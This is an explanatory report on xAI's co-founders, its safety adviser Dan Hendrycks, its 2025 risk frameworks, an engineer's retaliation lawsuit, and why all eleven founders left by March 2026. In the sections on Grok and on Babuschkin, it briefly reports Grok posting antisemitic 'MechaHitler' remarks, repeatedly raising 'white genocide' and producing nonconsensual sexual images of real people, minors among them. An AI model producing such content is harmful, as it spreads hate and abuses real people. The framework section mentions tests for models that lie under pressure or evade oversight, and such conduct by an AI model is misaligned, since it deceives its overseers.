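# xAI's founders, senior recruits and safety adviser: who joined, who left and why

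## The founding team of July 2023

xAI is the artificial intelligence company behind Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk, who also heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced it on 12 July 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of whom came from Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026.

Musk had already co-founded one AI laboratory, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2015. He explained why in a live audio discussion on Twitter two days after the xAI announcement (Readwise hosts an automatic transcript). Google had bought DeepMind, which by Musk's estimate put about three-quarters of the world's AI talent in one company, and he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page, then a close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Musk wanted a counterweight, and settled on a nonprofit that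 would publish its work. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. *Elon Musk might be forming an AI chatbot rival to ChatGPT* (Inquirer, 2023) attributes his exit to concerns about a conflict of interest, while *Elon Musk is leading a new AI startup* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) mentions only that the relationship had soured. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and later took about $13 billion from Microsoft. Musk came to regard it as "effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

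xAI itself has since changed owner once and name twice. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The second deal valued xAI at $250 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In July 2026 the company became SpaceXAI, a change that Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported on the 7th. On 4 October Musk promised another, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged everyone to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) carried the news, and the company adopted the name SpaceX Super Intelligence later that month.

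### Recruitment and launch

Musk was approaching researchers about a new laboratory by February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. Victor and Lessin broke the story in *Fighting ‘Woke AI,’ Musk Recruits Team to Develop OpenAI Rival*. Musk most wanted Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind, according to TechCentral's *Musk hires team to build ChatGPT rival* (2023). Fortune (2023) added that Musk had reportedly picked Babuschkin to lead the effort, though Musk had confirmed nothing. Babuschkin became xAI's chief engineer.

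The company came into legal existence on 9 March 2023. On that date, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported, a Nevada filing registered X.AI with Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, as secretary. Later the same month Musk signed an open letter calling on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while speeding up one's own project. (Hoffman had a stake in the matter, having co-founded a rival startup, Inflection AI.)

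By April a second DeepMind engineer, Manuel Kroiss, was known to be working with Musk alongside Babuschkin, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Generative AI Company Publicly Debuts* (2023). Kyle Kosic arrived from OpenAI in May. Public accounts say little about how the others joined, but their research papers show earlier ties. Babuschkin, Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Tony Wu all appear on the paper about AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Babuschkin also co-wrote Greg Yang's best-known paper. Wu, Christian Szegedy and Jimmy Ba had published together on mathematical reasoning in 2021, and Wu described Szegedy in the audio discussion as a close friend and long-term collaborator. Guodong Zhang and Wu both took their doctorates at the University of Toronto, where Ba taught. These ties don't establish who recruited whom, but they suggest that a good part of the team joined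 through people they had already worked with.

The short launch page, xAI (2023), gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe". It claimed several well-known methods and systems for the team "collectively", and named Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI would be separate from X Corp, Twitter's owner, but would work closely with Twitter and Tesla. Engadget reproduced the list of team members, all of whom were men.

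The discussion on 14 July partly explained what the goal meant in practice. Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Babuschkin said the plan was to keep the team small and expert and to give each person a great deal of computing power, which in his experience strongly predicted whether a project succeeded. Outsiders disagreed about whether that could work. Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, told SiliconANGLE that the recruits were strong but that rivals had hundreds of researchers and billions of dollars, which made the announcement "difficult to take seriously" as things stood.

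### The eleven co-founders

*xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) gave past employers for all of the eleven except Ba, whom Metz and McBride covered. The founders gave more detail about their own histories in the audio discussion.

| Co-founder | Last employer before xAI | Earlier posts and training | Best-known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind | OpenAI (nearly two years); DeepMind; briefly the Large Hadron Collider at CERN | AlphaStar; GPT-3.5 |
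| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind (six years) | Google | Engineering for AlphaStar and other large game-playing agents |
| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | Doctorate at Toronto | Autoformalization; Minerva |
| Christian Szegedy | Google (nearly 13 years) | – | Batch normalization; adversarial examples; the Inception image model |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto, assistant professor (on leave) | Vector Institute; DeepMind internship | Adam; layer normalization |
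| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind (over six years) | – | Reinforcement and imitation learning; AlphaStar |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla (nearly four years), with a brief stint at Twitter | US national laboratories; Palantir | Building and running large computing clusters |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | OnScale, a physics-simulation startup | Computing infrastructure for GPT-4 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research (over five years) | – | Tensor Programs; μTransfer |
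| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Google Brain internship; doctorate at Toronto | Optimization and the effects of batch size in training |
| Zihang Dai | Google (over three years) | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Transformer-XL |

If each person is counted once, by their last employer before xAI, seven came from Google or DeepMind and one each from OpenAI (Kosic), Microsoft (Yang), Tesla (Nordeen) and the University of Toronto (Ba). Counting every staff job raises OpenAI's total to two, because Babuschkin had worked there between jobs at DeepMind, but doesn't change the other totals. The Google and DeepMind total reaches eight only if Ba's internship is included. Two founders besides Ba had trained at Toronto.

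Some of the coverage from the time contains errors. Metz and McBride misspelled Dai's first name as "Zizhang" and described Zhang as a Toronto academic, when he had been a research scientist at DeepMind. Szegedy came from Google, not Microsoft; Yang was the only Microsoft researcher. SiliconANGLE credited the open letter on pausing AI to Hendrycks's center, but a different nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, organized it. Counts of "twelve founders" include Musk. The transcript of the audio discussion gives Guodong Zhang's name as "Squadron", and the "German projects" he had worked on at DeepMind were almost certainly Gemini, Google's family of language models.

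### The research behind the launch page

Several of the methods on the page concern training, which adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce its errors. At each step the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to move every parameter. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, sets the size of the move. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and corrects both for having started at zero. It then changes the parameter by −α·m/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter therefore moves faster when its gradients have the same sign than when they keep changing sign. Metz and McBride called the paper the most-cited in AI, with 95,460 citations by ResearchGate's count.

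Batch normalization, from a 2015 paper by Sergey Ioffe and Szegedy, deals with a different problem, the shifting scale of inputs to a network's later layers as its early layers change during training. The method subtracts from each signal its average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, then lets the network learn its own scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. In 2016, Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization, which computes the averages within a single example, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Layer normalization became standard in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

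Yang helped develop a cheaper way to tune large models. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying out many settings on a large model is very expensive. In work released in 2022, Yang, Edward Hu and eight co-authors, including Babuschkin, showed how to scale each layer's starting values and learning rate with the width of the network so that the best settings stay nearly the same as it grows. Engineers can then tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one, a method called μTransfer. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of that size.

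Transformer-XL (2019) let language models use context from earlier in a text. Transformers of the time processed text in fixed-length segments and carried no information from one to the next. Dai and Zhilin Yang were the joint lead authors, working with Yiming Yang, Jaime Carbonell, Quoc Le and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. They stored the network's internal state from the previous segment so that the network could use it when processing the next. They also encoded the position of words relative to one another, because absolute positions would have clashed between segments.

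Wu and Szegedy had been working on mathematics, including autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language that a computer can check line by line. In 2022 they and Albert Jiang, Wenda Li, Markus Rabe, Charles Staats and Mateja Jamnik found that a large language model, given only a few examples, could perfectly translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems. Minerva, a model from the same year, solved problems in ordinary language. A Google team trained an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out many step-by-step solutions to each problem, and took the most common answer. Wu was one of fourteen authors, with Aitor Lewkowycz listed first. He said in the audio discussion that Minerva outscored the average high-school student and that xAI planned to pursue a hybrid of the two approaches.

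AlphaStar was an even bigger collaboration. Its 2019 paper has more than forty authors, led by Oriol Vinyals, with Babuschkin second. The program first learned to imitate human StarCraft II players from recorded games. It then improved through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning), playing against a league of other versions of itself, some of which existed only to exploit its weaknesses. It eventually ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players.

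### Where the team was strong

The founders' expertise was mainly in training large models and in mathematics. Yang wanted xAI to develop what he called a "theory of everything for large neural networks", SiliconANGLE reported, and Szegedy said he had spent seven years trying to build an AI as good at mathematics as any human. Kroiss and Kosic had experience with the software that spreads training over thousands of chips. The exception was Nordeen, a technical program manager from Tesla, whose background in data centers, networks, power and cooling was useful to a company that meant to compete on computing power per person. He was the only founder to come from one of Musk's own businesses.

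No co-founder had made AI safety a main line of work, and none of the eleven described past work as safety research in the introductions on 14 July, but some had published related work. In 2013 Szegedy was lead author on the paper that brought adversarial examples to wide attention, written with Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus. They found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks too. Safety researchers have worked on the problem ever since. Yang worked on it at Microsoft, co-authoring papers in 2019 and 2020 with Hadi Salman and others on classifiers that come with a mathematical guarantee against any change below a certain size. Babuschkin was one of many co-authors on OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a code-writing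 model, which has a section on misalignment, where a model is able to do what its users intend but doesn't.

By that record, two people had done real work on robustness, which is only one part of safety. Robustness does not cover how to keep a highly capable system under human control, or how to tell whether it is deceiving its developers. On those questions, the launch discussion consisted mostly of Musk's theory that the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people. One founder, whom the transcript does not identify, said xAI's safety plans would rest on understanding how its models work inside, as aerospace engineers must understand a rocket before they can make it safe. Hendrycks, an adviser, was the only person on the launch page who worked on AI safety for a living.

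## Dan Hendrycks as safety adviser, 2023 to 2026

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Researchers already knew him for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies long used to compare their language models. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of human extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, according to TIME. Two months later, xAI listed Hendrycks on its launch page.

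### Appointment and terms

As a doctoral student in 2021, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would go back to building advanced AI in 2023, though he didn't expect to be involved. When the press reported in spring 2023 that Musk was planning a new laboratory, the center warned in its newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, that the laboratory would probably increase competition between developers and leave them less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, to ask how the company planned to approach safety. Interviews followed, and he met Musk only late in the process. He told TIME that his graduate research on safety had helped him get the post.

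xAI paid him $1 a year and gave him no equity, terms he said he chose to avoid conflicts of interest. He went on running the center. A contributor profile from a Singapore government conference, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), described the role as one he held "independently". That independence had a cost, because an outside adviser with no executive power can recommend that a company delay a model but can't delay it himself.

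He later advised Scale AI and Meta as well. He joined Scale AI, which labels training data for other AI companies, in November 2024, again without equity. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

Hendrycks still faced questions about his financial interests despite his token pay. He had played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety rules for the most powerful models. Critics pointed out that he was an investor in Gray Swan AI, a startup whose auditing tools the bill might have helped to sell. He answered that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser, Goldman reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Musk was one of the few heads of AI companies who had supported it, but he had called for AI regulation for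 years, and there is no public evidence that Hendrycks persuaded him.

### The case for accepting

Hendrycks stood by his newsletter's warning after taking the job, telling TIME, "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor." He said he had raised this with Musk when they first met, and that Musk had agreed not to try to "win the extinction race".

Hendrycks joined anyway because he thought xAI would exist with or without him. Musk had the money to make it a "top-tier" company, so Hendrycks preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. He did not expect this to fix the underlying problem, which he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with. He called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction" from his main worry, an arms race between militaries, which he gave an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed most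 or all of humanity.

The Center for AI Safety was more cautious in its newsletter after his appointment. In July 2023 it wrote that xAI's effect on AI risk was unclear, because another top laboratory might make competition worse but might also direct Musk's resources toward reducing the danger. In the same item, it disclosed that Hendrycks was advising the company and on what terms.

An obvious objection is that a respected adviser makes a company look careful whether or not it takes his advice. At least one person seems to have joined xAI partly for that reason. Devin Kim, an engineer, says he asked to speak to Hendrycks and the co-founder Guodong Zhang about safety before accepting a job there in 2024, and that those conversations were important to his decision. His account appears in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the lawsuit his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight later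 filed against the company. Hendrycks doesn't appear to have answered the objection directly. The closest he comes is his argument that xAI would be built anyway, but that covers what he might prevent by being there and leaves out what his reputation might do for the company.

### What he said about Grok

Hendrycks made his best-known public comment on Grok's safety testing in July 2025. xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a major model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it for that. Hendrycks replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but xAI had not published the results at that point, so outsiders had only his word for it.

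On 8 July, the day before the release, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler", its worst public failure up to then. The following winter, users got Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) described the reaction as a global uproar. Hendrycks made no widely reported statement about either episode.

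### The two risk frameworks

xAI's most concrete safety promises are in two documents from 2025. In its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) dealt mainly with two dangers: that someone might use Grok to cause mass harm, and that people might lose control of an AI system.

xAI identified the steps an attacker must complete to make a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting hold of restricted materials or altering a pathogen. It consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and other specialists about these steps. Separate AI filters check users' conversations for those narrow topics and replace Grok's answer with a brief refusal. xAI also built a test set of harmless and restricted questions, and required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones before release. It had not yet drawn up a similar list of steps for cyberattacks. Its safeguards included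 filters for questions about cyberterrorism, but it said it relied for now on training and instructing Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

The release condition for loss of control is much looser. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a question asked neutrally with its answer to the same question under pressure to lie. The company said it planned to add more thresholds, but four months later it had not.

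xAI (2025) issued the second document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, on 30 December to comply with a new California law on frontier AI. Both numerical thresholds stayed the same. The company adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident; in August it had used more than a hundred deaths or the same sum. It also promised to check for risks such as a model evading oversight before using that model widely inside the company. Unnamed "risk owners", whom the August version had made responsible for reducing particular risks, now had to carry out periodic audits as well.

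Both documents give xAI considerable discretion. In each, the company reserved the right to release a model if it judged that the benefits outweighed a risk that a benchmark had revealed, and it said only that it "may" take many of the other measures. Neither threshold measures hateful posts or sexual images, so the thresholds would not have caught either of Grok's public scandals.

Neither framework lists Hendrycks as an author or adviser, and no public account credits him with writing them. But he co-wrote the papers behind MASK and two of the other tests xAI adopted: WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for making weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills. This is weak evidence of his influence, because other AI companies have used some of the same tests without having him as an adviser.

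### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The fullest account of what Hendrycks did at xAI comes from Kim's lawsuit, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. Kim joined the company in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the platform its staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. After a promotion that December, he reported to the co-founder Jimmy Ba.

By Kim's account, Hendrycks was an active adviser. In December 2024 Kim complained to him and Ba that safety had too few resources, and the next month he told them he feared Grok could help someone build a bomb or a biological weapon. In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began a joint study of Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. The early results showed that Grok had biases and needed better training, and Kim says he warned Ba about them.

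Kim alleges that when he, Hendrycks and others asked for stronger safety measures, Ba told them that "AI safety is useless", according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, and on another occasion that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that, until Musk stepped in, Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing that European rules required. Ba fired Kim on 15 September, the week Kim was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders. Less than four weeks earlier, xAI had promised in its August framework to protect employees from retaliation if they anonymously reported breaches of the framework.

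Kim blames Ba far more than Musk, who he says expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly. But Kim's lawyers also attribute the "MechaHitler" episode to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in Grok, and they say Musk's stated goal was a model that rejected anything he saw as "woke". Those passages make it harder to blame the whole problem on Ba disobeying Musk.

These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them. Hendrycks would not be a neutral witness either, because his organization, the Center for AI Safety, appointed Kim to the new post of president on 2 June, a week before the suit (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). But Kim gives dates and names colleagues, including Keiran Paster, a research leader who he says approved the bias study, so internal messages and testimony could confirm or contradict much of his story.

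Kim is seeking unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned initial public offering. Neither SpaceX nor xAI immediately responded to questions about the suit, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim repeated his allegations on 16 October at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported that SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and sent a representative to this one only after the council subpoenaed it. Asked about Kim's firing, a SpaceX government relations manager replied, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterward that she believed the manager was lying under oath, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*,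 who reported no evidence for the accusation. A large company's lobbyist may not know about one dismissal, but SpaceX had still not publicly explained why Kim lost his job. No ruling in the case has been reported.

### The end of his company work

By 18 November 2026, Hendrycks's profile listed xAI as a past role, and he had said that he no longer advised AI companies because they were too constrained to improve matters much. That day he spoke at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, where the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours before (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

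Barbaro's remark gives a date for the end of Hendrycks's company work in general, but not for each post, and the date his xAI role ended is not public. The Singapore profile still listed him as an adviser to xAI in April 2025, and according to Kim he was working on Grok that June. If he stayed until November 2026, he spent five months advising a company that the president of his own organization was suing.

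His explanation partly supports the objection to his taking the job. In 2023 he thought competition was the main danger but that advice from inside could still do some good. By 2026 he thought the companies had too little freedom to act on such advice. At the summit he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

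### Who was responsible for safety inside xAI

Ba was the co-founder responsible for safety until he left in February 2026. If Kim's account is accurate, Ba thought safety was pointless, and only Musk, not Hendrycks, had the authority to overrule him.

xAI's safety staff under Ba was small, and it was shrinking before the scandal over sexual images. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of its leaders had left in the preceding weeks: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior.

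The company does not appear to have publicly named anyone to take over Ba's responsibility for safety. SpaceX is one of six companies that have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

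## How all eleven co-founders left, 2024 to March 2026

Three of xAI's eleven co-founders left during its first two and a half years. The other eight left between January and the end of March 2026.

| Co-founder | Last role at xAI | Date of exit | Stated reason | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | June 2024 | None given | OpenAI; Project Prometheus (2026) |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher | February 2025 | None given | Morph; Math Inc. |
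| Igor Babuschkin | Engineering, infrastructure and applied AI | 13 August 2025 | To support AI safety research and startups | Babuschkin Ventures; River AI (2026) |
| Greg Yang | Researcher | January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | Time for his "next chapter" | – |
| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To "recalibrate" | – |
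| Toby Pohlen | Head of Macrohard (AI agents) | Late February 2026 | None given | – |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | By mid-March 2026 | None given | Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of Imagine (images and video) | 12 March 2026 | None given | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pretraining | March 2026 | None given | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Operations | 27 March 2026 | None given | – |

Sources disagree on a few of these dates. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) dated Wu's announcement to Monday 9 February, while The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) dated it to the 10th, perhaps because of time zones. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026) counted only two exits in February, which leaves out Pohlen, but its total of nine by 16 March adds up only if he is included. It also reported that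 two co-founders left in the week of 9 March, evidently Zhang and Dai. The Next Web reported both that Kroiss had told people "this month" that he was leaving and that he had left in the last week of March.

Many news reports in February said that half of the founders had left, a count of six out of twelve that included Musk, or six of eleven without him.

### Igor Babuschkin and River AI

Babuschkin explained his departure more fully in public than any other co-founder, in a post on X on his last day. He wrote that he had built many of the early tools xAI used to train its models, and later ran engineering, infrastructure and applied AI projects. He also described helping to build Colossus, the company's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which he said the team built in 120 days.

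Igor Babuschkin traced his decision to a dinner with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter on pausing AI. Tegmark showed him a photograph of his two young sons and asked how people could build AI so that children like them would grow up safely. The conversation affected Babuschkin deeply, according to The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*. He planned to start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, to support AI safety research and back startups building AI to "advance humanity". Musk replied, "Thanks for helping build @xAI!", and added that the company would not be where it was without him.

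The Decoder suggested that ethical concerns may have contributed to his exit, though it noted that Babuschkin did not make that link himself. The timing gives this some support. Grok had praised Hitler the month before, xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and a new feature was letting users make nude videos of public figures. Two months before the Hitler episode, the chatbot had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, as SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) noted. But scandals were so frequent that an exit at almost any point that summer would have come soon after one.

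His post contained no criticism of xAI. He recalled talking with Musk for hours when they first met, and wrote that Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and that the two had a "shared vision". He also thanked Musk for teaching him a "maniacal sense of urgency", which he would be unlikely to praise if he thought the company was rushing out unsafe models. Departing founders have reasons to be polite, especially if they still own shares, so his praise is not strong evidence that he was content. But little besides the timing of his departure suggests that he left in protest.

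Babuschkin's next move doesn't support that case much either. He incorporated a company, River AI, in Nevada on 20 April 2026, and by 11 August it had raised $1.1 billion. The investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train*. Forbes had reported in May that he was seeking up to $1 billion, at a valuation of as much as $5 billion, and intended to invest up to $100 million himself.

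River AI helps businesses adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of renting a model from a large laboratory. Its methods include low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which hold far fewer numbers than W. It therefore needs much less memory than ordinary retraining, which may change every number in W, and each customer's changes fit in a small file. River AI also offers reinforcement learning, and says a complex run takes 15 to 20 minutes and doesn't require the customer to have an infrastructure team. Its longer-term plans include hardware for running personal AI close to its user.

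Babuschkin wants AI to be "open, freely available, and affordable", and to serve its user rather than the lab that trained it. People worried about weak safeguards don't usually argue for this, because a customer who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. River AI looks more like a return to building AI than a continuation of the safety fund he had announced a year earlier.

### January to March 2026

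Yang was the first to leave in 2026. He announced in January, before the SpaceX merger, that he had Lyme disease and would step back to an informal advisory role while he dealt with it. Nobody appears to have offered evidence of another reason.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. A week later Wu, who reported directly to Musk, announced that he was leaving, and Ba followed the next day. At least six other researchers had left within a few weeks, by Nolan's count of public posts.

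On 11 February, the day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff at a meeting that he was reorganizing the company into four teams. One would work on the Grok chatbot and its voice features, another on coding and a third on Imagine. The fourth would run Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of a software company. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He later made the meeting public on X.

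Leaders of the new teams soon began to leave. Pohlen left weeks after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard, and the company reportedly paused the project. Zhang, who oversaw Imagine, announced his exit on 12 March. Value The Markets' *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO* said he also led the coding team, and linked his resignation to Musk's complaints about coding problems in his area. The source is weak, because Value The Markets is an investment website summarizing other reports. If it is right, three of the four teams lost their leaders within about a month.

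Managers from SpaceX and Tesla were also reportedly reviewing xAI employees' work during this period. It isn't clear how much the review contributed to any co-founder's exit.

On the day Zhang left, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) dated the post to Thursday, 12 March; The Next Web gave the 13th. Musk compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla. He also admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

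That left Kroiss and Nordeen. Kroiss ran pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Nordeen was the only founder recruited from Musk's own businesses, and Business Insider called him Musk's "right-hand operator". He was the last to leave, on Friday 27 March.

### Why they left

Musk's explanation changed between February and March. At first he presented the exits as a normal part of growth. He told staff that some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones, according to a New York Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited. He wrote on X that the reorganization was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) points out that this wording left open whether they had resigned or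 been dismissed.

That account fits Wu and Ba, who left just before the reorganization, better than it fits the founders who left afterward. Musk gave Pohlen a senior job in the new structure, so he presumably did not think the company had outgrown Pohlen. A company that was built wrong also has a different problem from one that has moved on to its next stage.

The March statement is more believable as an admission because it was awkward for Musk to make. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI in January, and its shareholders were suing him for directing their money into his own venture. By saying that xAI needed rebuilding, he helped their case. But he also implied that the people who had built the company were at fault, though he had been in charge from the start.

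The founders who posted farewells said almost nothing about problems. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team "as a friend". He wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the gradients used in training, and predicted that self-improving AI systems would probably go live within twelve months. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reported both remarks. Wu also thanked Musk, recalled the battles they had fought together, and wrote that a small team equipped with AI could now "move mountains". His post reads as if he wanted to start a company, although he didn't say so.

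Unnamed sources described a much less friendly atmosphere. The Financial Times reported that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models, as Musk tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic (carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026)). Nolan cited another Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated that people were using xAI's "companions", chatbots designed as virtual friends, less than he had hoped.

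One former employee told The Verge that many staff had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. Staff also felt stuck in a "catch-up phase", copying what rivals had already done, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reported that Musk answered the criticism by saying safety was everyone's job at xAI.

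These accounts may well explain why some employees left, but they are poor evidence of why the co-founders did. The Verge's sources were not identified as founders, and no co-founder has publicly said that he left because xAI neglected safety. Ba is especially unlikely to have left for that reason. If the engineer Devin Kim's lawsuit is accurate, Ba was the executive who called safety useless.

The reports of tension over pace and performance are more convincing, at least for Ba and Zhang, because they include specific disputes and match Musk's public comments about speed and the failure of the coding tools. The friendly farewells don't contradict these reports, since people can resign under pressure and still thank their boss. For Pohlen, Dai, Kroiss and Nordeen, there is little on the record beyond when they left.

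Money probably made leaving easier. Curry expected more founders to leave after the merger to cash in their stock, and The Decoder reported that several people who had left were using money from the deal to start companies. The Next Web argued that xAI's problems must be organizational, since the founders left when it had just received a $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. That doesn't quite follow, because a high valuation is a reason to stay only for founders who would lose their shares by leaving. Those who already own their shares can use them to fund their next company. However, the merger can't explain the first four exits, and being able to afford to leave doesn't in itself give someone a reason to go.

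Poaching by rival laboratories seems to explain few of the departures. Of the co-founders whose next employer is known, only Kosic went straight to one of xAI's large competitors, even though Meta was reportedly offering top researchers as much as $300 million over four years.

### After xAI

Kosic returned to OpenAI, where he had worked before xAI, and joined its technical staff. In 2026 he moved to Project Prometheus, a startup Jeff Bezos founded in 2025 to apply AI to the physical world, including industry.

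Szegedy went back to mathematics. He became chief scientist at Morph, an AI startup, and later worked at Math Inc., which develops AI for autoformalization, the translation of mathematics into a form that computers can check. He and Wu had worked on autoformalization at Google.

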